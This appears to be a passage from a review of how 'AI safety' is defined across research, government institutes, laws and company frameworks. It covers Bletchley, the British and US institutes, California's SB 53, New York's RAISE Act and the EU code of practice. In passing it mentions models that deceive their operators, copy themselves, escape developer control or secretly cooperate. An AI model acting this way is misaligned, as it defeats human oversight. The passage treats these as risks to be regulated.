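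The largest group of papers in the review dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, and the smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering. Their search made this result likely, because the search terms included "robust", a standard word in papers about noisy data, but not "fair", "bias" or "privacy". The databases also don't cover the forums where people who fear catastrophe often publish. The review establishes that a good deal of peer-reviewed research is presented as making AI safe without any mention of extinction, but it cannot show what share of the field that research represents.

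In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, the same two researchers sorted papers by where they came from. They counted all 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences as ethics, and took the 1,780 safety papers from the earlier review and from their list of laboratories and authors. This avoids guessing what a paper is about, but it leaves out ethics papers at general conferences, which make up two thirds of all ethics papers by Silva and Oduro's count.

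Researchers compared AI safety and AI ethics papers by turning each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring how close the lists were. The two sets of papers have grown more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. Both now deal with unreliable benchmarks, the sources of training data and the malicious use of AI. Other subjects still appear almost entirely in one set, such as the management of workers by algorithm in ethics papers and AI agents that secretly cooperate in safety papers.

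The researchers warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. A shared interest in language models could have the same effect. Silva and Oduro found no comparable change in the share of safety papers that mention social harm, which was 10.6% in 2020–2022 and 11.3% in 2023–2025. The fields may be converging on the same systems and problems without agreeing on why they matter.

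### Separating safety from capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find a boundary by testing whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. If they don't, a company could present any larger model as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical knowledge. These scores form a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. A standard statistical method finds the weighting of the tests, PC₁, along which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is then

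capability score = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then compared how it ranked the models with how each safety benchmark ranked them. A correlation of 100% would mean that the benchmark ranks the models exactly as general capability does.

The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which uses language models to grade answers in a conversation, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two alignment benchmarks behaved much like additional ability tests. Ren and colleagues proposed defining AI safety research as a set of goals that researchers can separate empirically from general improvements in capability.

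This proposal would exclude a lot of work that prevents harm. If a medical model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, patients are safer, even when the improvement comes from general capability. The proposal makes more sense as advice about where extra effort is needed, since companies will improve general capability anyway. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good. The models they tested, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now far behind the best ones, so the exact correlations may have changed. Their recommendation that every new safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability does not depend on those figures.

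Silva and Oduro cite this research as their reason for separating reliability from safety, but they sort papers by topic and don't measure correlations. Their categories don't match Ren and colleagues' findings well. They count 398 papers on alignment training as safety, although standard alignment benchmarks mostly correlated with capability in Ren and colleagues' tests. They exclude work on the robustness of vision models from safety, although Ren and colleagues say some methods have made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable.

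### Outside the conferences

The community that grew up around catastrophic risk did much of its organizing outside academic conferences. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a qualitative study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes it as an epistemic community, whose members share moral convictions as well as claims about what is true. Its ideas spread in four ways: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Counts of conference papers cover only some of the research papers and none of the other three.

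The study does not examine parallel communities in depth, so it provides little evidence about how far the AI safety community is from AI ethics. It does suggest that a close-knit community can still have access to power. Members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organizations, according to Princeton CITP, the university technology-policy centre where Ahmed presented the research.

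Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Newcomers to interpretability, for example, repeated years of earlier work on probes. Having their own institutions also let researchers publish quickly and study questions that reviewers might have considered too speculative.

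Where researchers work may also explain some of the separation. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They counted ethics and bias as one of eight topics within that category, so their results could not show a boundary between safety and ethics. They did find that companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while most of the influential work on ethics and bias came from universities.

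Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly few papers co-written by people at the companies and the universities. If fairness researchers mostly work at universities and alignment researchers at companies, some may not collaborate simply because they have different employers. Roytburg and Miller did not record where their authors worked, so their network does not show how much of the separation is due to employers rather than fields.

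## How governments, companies and laws have drawn the line

Officials have less freedom than researchers to leave the meaning of "AI safety" open, because ministers have to tell institutes what to test and legislatures have to tell companies which risks to report. Since 2023 governments have made many such choices, and some have reversed theirs within two years.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

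Britain held the first AI Safety Summit on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration lists safety as one of ten critically important concerns, along with fairness, explainability, privacy and bias mitigation.

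The declaration then turns to "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, meaning risks from the most capable general-purpose models and from some specialized systems with comparably dangerous abilities. It names deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The work the governments agreed to do covers only these frontier risks. Tasioulas's complaint that the declaration stretched safety to cover nearly every human value therefore fits the opening paragraphs much better than the plans.

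Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, spoke at the American embassy in London on the day the summit opened. A White House note to reporters listed "Defining AI Safety" among her goals (American Presidency Project, 2023). In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. After each example, she asked whether this was not "existential" for the person or the family. Wang interprets her remarks as challenging the summit's framing by raising the question of whose safety is at stake.

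Harris was using "existential" in a different sense from the people she was answering, since losing health cover can ruin a man's life without threatening humanity. But her definition doesn't depend on that word. It covers threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity, so it is close to the broad definition.

The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights only partly supports Alondra Nelson's claim that early work on safety had always been broad. Wang cites the Blueprint, which Nelson's own administration published, as an example of a wide idea of safety that includes bias. But protection from algorithmic discrimination and "safe and effective systems" are separate principles among the Blueprint's five.

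### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute as the summit ended. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised research on every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to people losing control of AI completely. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early testing:

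- **Dual-use capabilities**, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon.
- **Societal impacts**, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security**, or how easily people can break a model's safeguards.
- **Loss of control**, for instance because a model can deceive its operators or copy itself.

The same paper suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias. In February 2024 the institute described a test of whether a language model's career advice varied with a young person's background.

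A year later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a new Labour government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and quoted Kyle as promising that its work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected the "priorities they have always focussed on".

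Kyle's claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's founding paper, which listed bias among the first things to test. It is easier to defend if he meant where most of the effort went. The results the institute published on five leading models in May 2024 covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, autonomous agents and safeguards. Bias may have been a stated priority that never received much attention.

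The change did not bring the institute fully into line with the narrow definition either. Its new tasks included tackling AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and fraud, which are serious crimes, though a single fraud is not a catastrophe. The new name also doesn't follow the distinction in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, where security concerns deliberate attacks and safety concerns unintended harm. Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the government also had to consider risks from the models themselves. Under the paper's distinction, both those risks and bias would count as safety. The new remit seems to follow the responsibilities of the police and the security services more than any theory about AI.

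Kyle wrote in his letter that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI. The government offered up to £400,000 when it announced the competition in October 2023, whereas the team that became the institute started with £100 million. The comparison is incomplete, because regulators also spend money on discrimination and testing frontier models is expensive, but it shows that work handled elsewhere can be on a much smaller scale. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told reporters that he was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

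The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That wording would allow it to study bias again without another name change.

### The American institute changes its mission

Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in her London speech. It would create standards for testing whether models were safe for public use. The institute became part of NIST, the standards agency whose framework lists safety and fairness separately. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the US Department of Commerce told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also told it to compare American systems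 with those of rival countries, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

Two commentators disagreed about what the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute meant. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from public accountability and long-term risk towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed that the institute would continue its core mission under a new name.

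Each is partly right. The institute had already set up a task force on AI and national security in November 2024, under President Biden, so its practical work had never been as broad as Harris's speech. But promoting American industry was new for a safety institute. The word "demonstrable" may also matter to people who hold the narrow definition, because researchers on loss of control often study dangers that nobody can demonstrate yet. Lutnick's examples do not include such dangers.

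The government remained concerned about bias. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new agreement that dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the renamed centre to test whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points. The centre included such a test in its September report on the Chinese company DeepSeek.

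Democrats wanted the government to check AI models for discrimination, while Republicans wanted it to check for political slant and foreign propaganda. A researcher could test for both kinds of bias in much the same way, by asking a model many matched questions and looking for a consistent slant in the answers. The official idea of safety widened in 2023 and changed again in 2025 for political reasons, and neither change followed from a discovery about how models work.

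### Two editions of the international report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its two full editions sort risks into the same three groups but differ in which risks they put in each group.

| Group of risks | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | Much the same |
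| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, unequal research capacity between countries, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) classifies bias as a malfunction, alongside loss of control. Its chapter on bias covers race and gender but also less familiar subjects such as age. Papers at the 2023 FAccT conference were twice as likely to address race and gender as age, although language models often leave older people out or stereotype them. The chapter describes some measures against bias as substantial improvements that do not always work. The rest of the report reaches roughly the same conclusion about safeguards in general.

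"Malfunction" is an imperfect heading for some of these cases. The health-care program that predicted cost did what its developers had trained it to do, but so do many systems with a bad proxy objective. The heading therefore fits bias at least as well as it fits some alignment failures.

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept only "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains in the foreword that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. This test differs from the narrow definition's. The new edition still covers lost jobs and adds a chapter on human autonomy, though neither has to involve a sudden disaster. The remaining subjects all change as models become more capable.

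Some kinds of bias would pass that test too. The 2025 edition reported that researchers had recently found subtler forms, such as models that respond differently to people who write in a dialect. The better reason for leaving bias out is that other reports cover it. Neither edition covers self-driving cars, because both deal only with general-purpose AI.

### Catastrophic risk in American law

California passed the first American law on the most capable AI models in September 2025. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, or SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly bill analysis gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

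Under the Act's definition, the harm must both reach the threshold in a single incident and come about in one of three ways. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the size of the harm alongside three other items, as if any one of the four were enough.

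New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, using a different term from California's and a higher casualty threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with lawmakers. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a new one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Hochul signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

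The table compares these definitions with the European Union's.

| | California, and New York as amended | New York's first version | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Systemic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 50 | At least 100 | No number |
| Financial damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | No number |
| How the harm comes about | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, escape from control | Weapons, or unsupervised conduct that would be a serious crime | Any way specific to the most capable general-purpose models |
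| Does it mention fundamental rights? | No | No | Yes |

A discriminatory hiring program could turn away a million people and still not meet the American threshold, because it doesn't kill or injure anyone. Slow deaths from a faulty medical algorithm wouldn't count either, however many there were, because they wouldn't come from a single incident. The single-incident limit is practical for a legislature, because investigators can trace one incident to a particular model much more easily than a slow rise in deaths.

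Most state laws on AI deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. New York's RAISE Act, which has the word "safety" in its title, deals with catastrophe instead.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also significantly affect the European market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so large-scale discrimination could plausibly count as a systemic risk.

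The code of practice for the EU's AI Act became the subject of a dispute over whether large-scale discrimination should count as a systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the code in four rounds, and companies can sign it to show that they are complying with the Act. The drafts of November and December 2024 listed large-scale discrimination as one of the main systemic risks, next to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a second list of risks for companies to consider. The final code of July 2025 requires every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the code includes risks to non-discrimination as one of many examples.

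The definition partly supports both sides. It requires a risk to be specific to the most capable models, and discrimination is not, since a simple program that predicted medical costs has caused it. But a single model that screens applicants for thousands of employers could give them all the same bias, and someone rejected by one may have nowhere else to apply. That danger comes from the reach of general-purpose models. The final wording lets each company decide how seriously to take it.

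The EU's AI Act deals with most discrimination through its rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring. These rules set requirements for data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Cars mostly fall outside the Act's direct requirements because the EU approves vehicles under separate legislation.

The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, while those for credit scoring and similar uses do not apply until December 2027. Because the two sets of obligations are separate, lawmakers could delay protection from biased decisions without changing the rules on weapons and loss of control.

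### Hiring programs and driverless cars

New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023 under Local Law 144. An employer who uses a program to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the program. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

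If a program selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The employer must publish this ratio but can keep using the program, because the law sets no minimum. The ratio is close to the demographic parity measure and shares its weaknesses. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, while the RAISE Act creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

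California draws a similar line for cars. On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits after concluding that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The Bletchley summit opened eight days later, and its programme did not include cars.

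The department already had the power to take Cruise's cars off the road, so it could act without any discussion of Cruise at the summit. This is the best practical argument for dividing the work. A vehicle regulator has inspectors, permits and a record of crashes, and an institute that tests chatbots for knowledge of biology would add little. The Cruise crash can still count as an AI safety failure. The software misjudged what had happened and carried out a manoeuvre that would have been sensible in almost any other situation, a problem that also affects AI agents.

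### What companies' safety frameworks cover

Leading AI companies have drawn their own lines in frontier safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company must strengthen its security and monitor users more closely before release. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, several of these companies promised to write such a framework.

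Bengio and colleagues compare the frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in early 2026. Eleven explicitly cover biological or chemical weapons, and most cover cyberattacks. Many also cover AI systems that do AI research or act without supervision. Only two mention discrimination:

- **NVIDIA** lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" with cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. It gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5. A model with the highest score needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.
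- **Cohere** covers harm from ordinary use as well as malicious use. One of its examples is an output that leads to illegal discrimination, and another is insecure computer code. It judges how likely and how severe each harm would be in the customer's situation.

Cohere sells mainly to businesses, which may explain its approach, since a bank that buys a model can be sued over a biased decision long before anyone uses the model to make a weapon. Both companies show that a framework can cover discrimination and still keep its rules on catastrophe. Cohere's method of combining likelihood and severity is also closer to traditional safety engineering than the methods in most other frameworks. Bengio and colleagues point out that frontier frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

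Silva and Oduro object that the other frameworks do not require a company to act when its model treats racial groups differently or puts Black people at a disadvantage in housing or employment. They add that companies wrote these rules internally, without consulting the communities that might be affected. More broadly, they claim that developers, government institutes and research non-profits now decide which failures require action, citing among other work a study of corporate talk about safety that De, Lima and Zou presented at the CHI conference in 2026.

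A company that leaves discrimination out of its framework may still address it elsewhere. Microsoft's framework, for example, allows the release of a model with low or medium frontier risk only if the model also meets the requirements of the company's Responsible AI programme, which covers fairness. Several frameworks commit the company to stopping a release or even halting development if a model is too dangerous, but few companies have made a comparable public promise about bias.

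Companies also disagree about whether their frameworks should cover persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included persuasion, but its second, in April 2025, left it to the company's other policies. A few months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies made opposite choices even though they build similar products and had access to much the same research.

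### Where funders stop

Funders sometimes draw the line elsewhere. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme partly funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The call excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy.

This rule separates safety from general capability, as the later proposal by Ren and colleagues does, regardless of the size of the harm. A team that made a pedestrian detector more accurate overall would probably have failed the test, even if the detector then missed fewer children. The team would have had a much better chance if it had trained the detector to recognize when fog made it unreliable.

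### One model under several laws

These divisions are hardest to maintain when one model does many jobs. Suppose an employer in New York City uses a leading language model to screen job applications in 2027. Local Law 144 requires the employer to have the results audited, while the RAISE Act requires the model's developer to publish how it manages catastrophic risk. If the audit shows that the model favours one group, the employer is responsible for the hiring decisions but can't inspect the model's internals. The developer can, but the RAISE Act doesn't require it to address bias in hiring.

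The correction that Karvonen and Marks tested would need that access. The employer could try a different instruction, buy another model or go back to reading the applications, but none of these would help the next employer who uses the same model.

An office can deal with a harm separately when it has its own remedy, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did when it suspended Cruise's permits. But the developer of a general-purpose model may be best placed to fix hiring bias in it, because the developer's safety team already has the tools and staff to study the model's internal computations.
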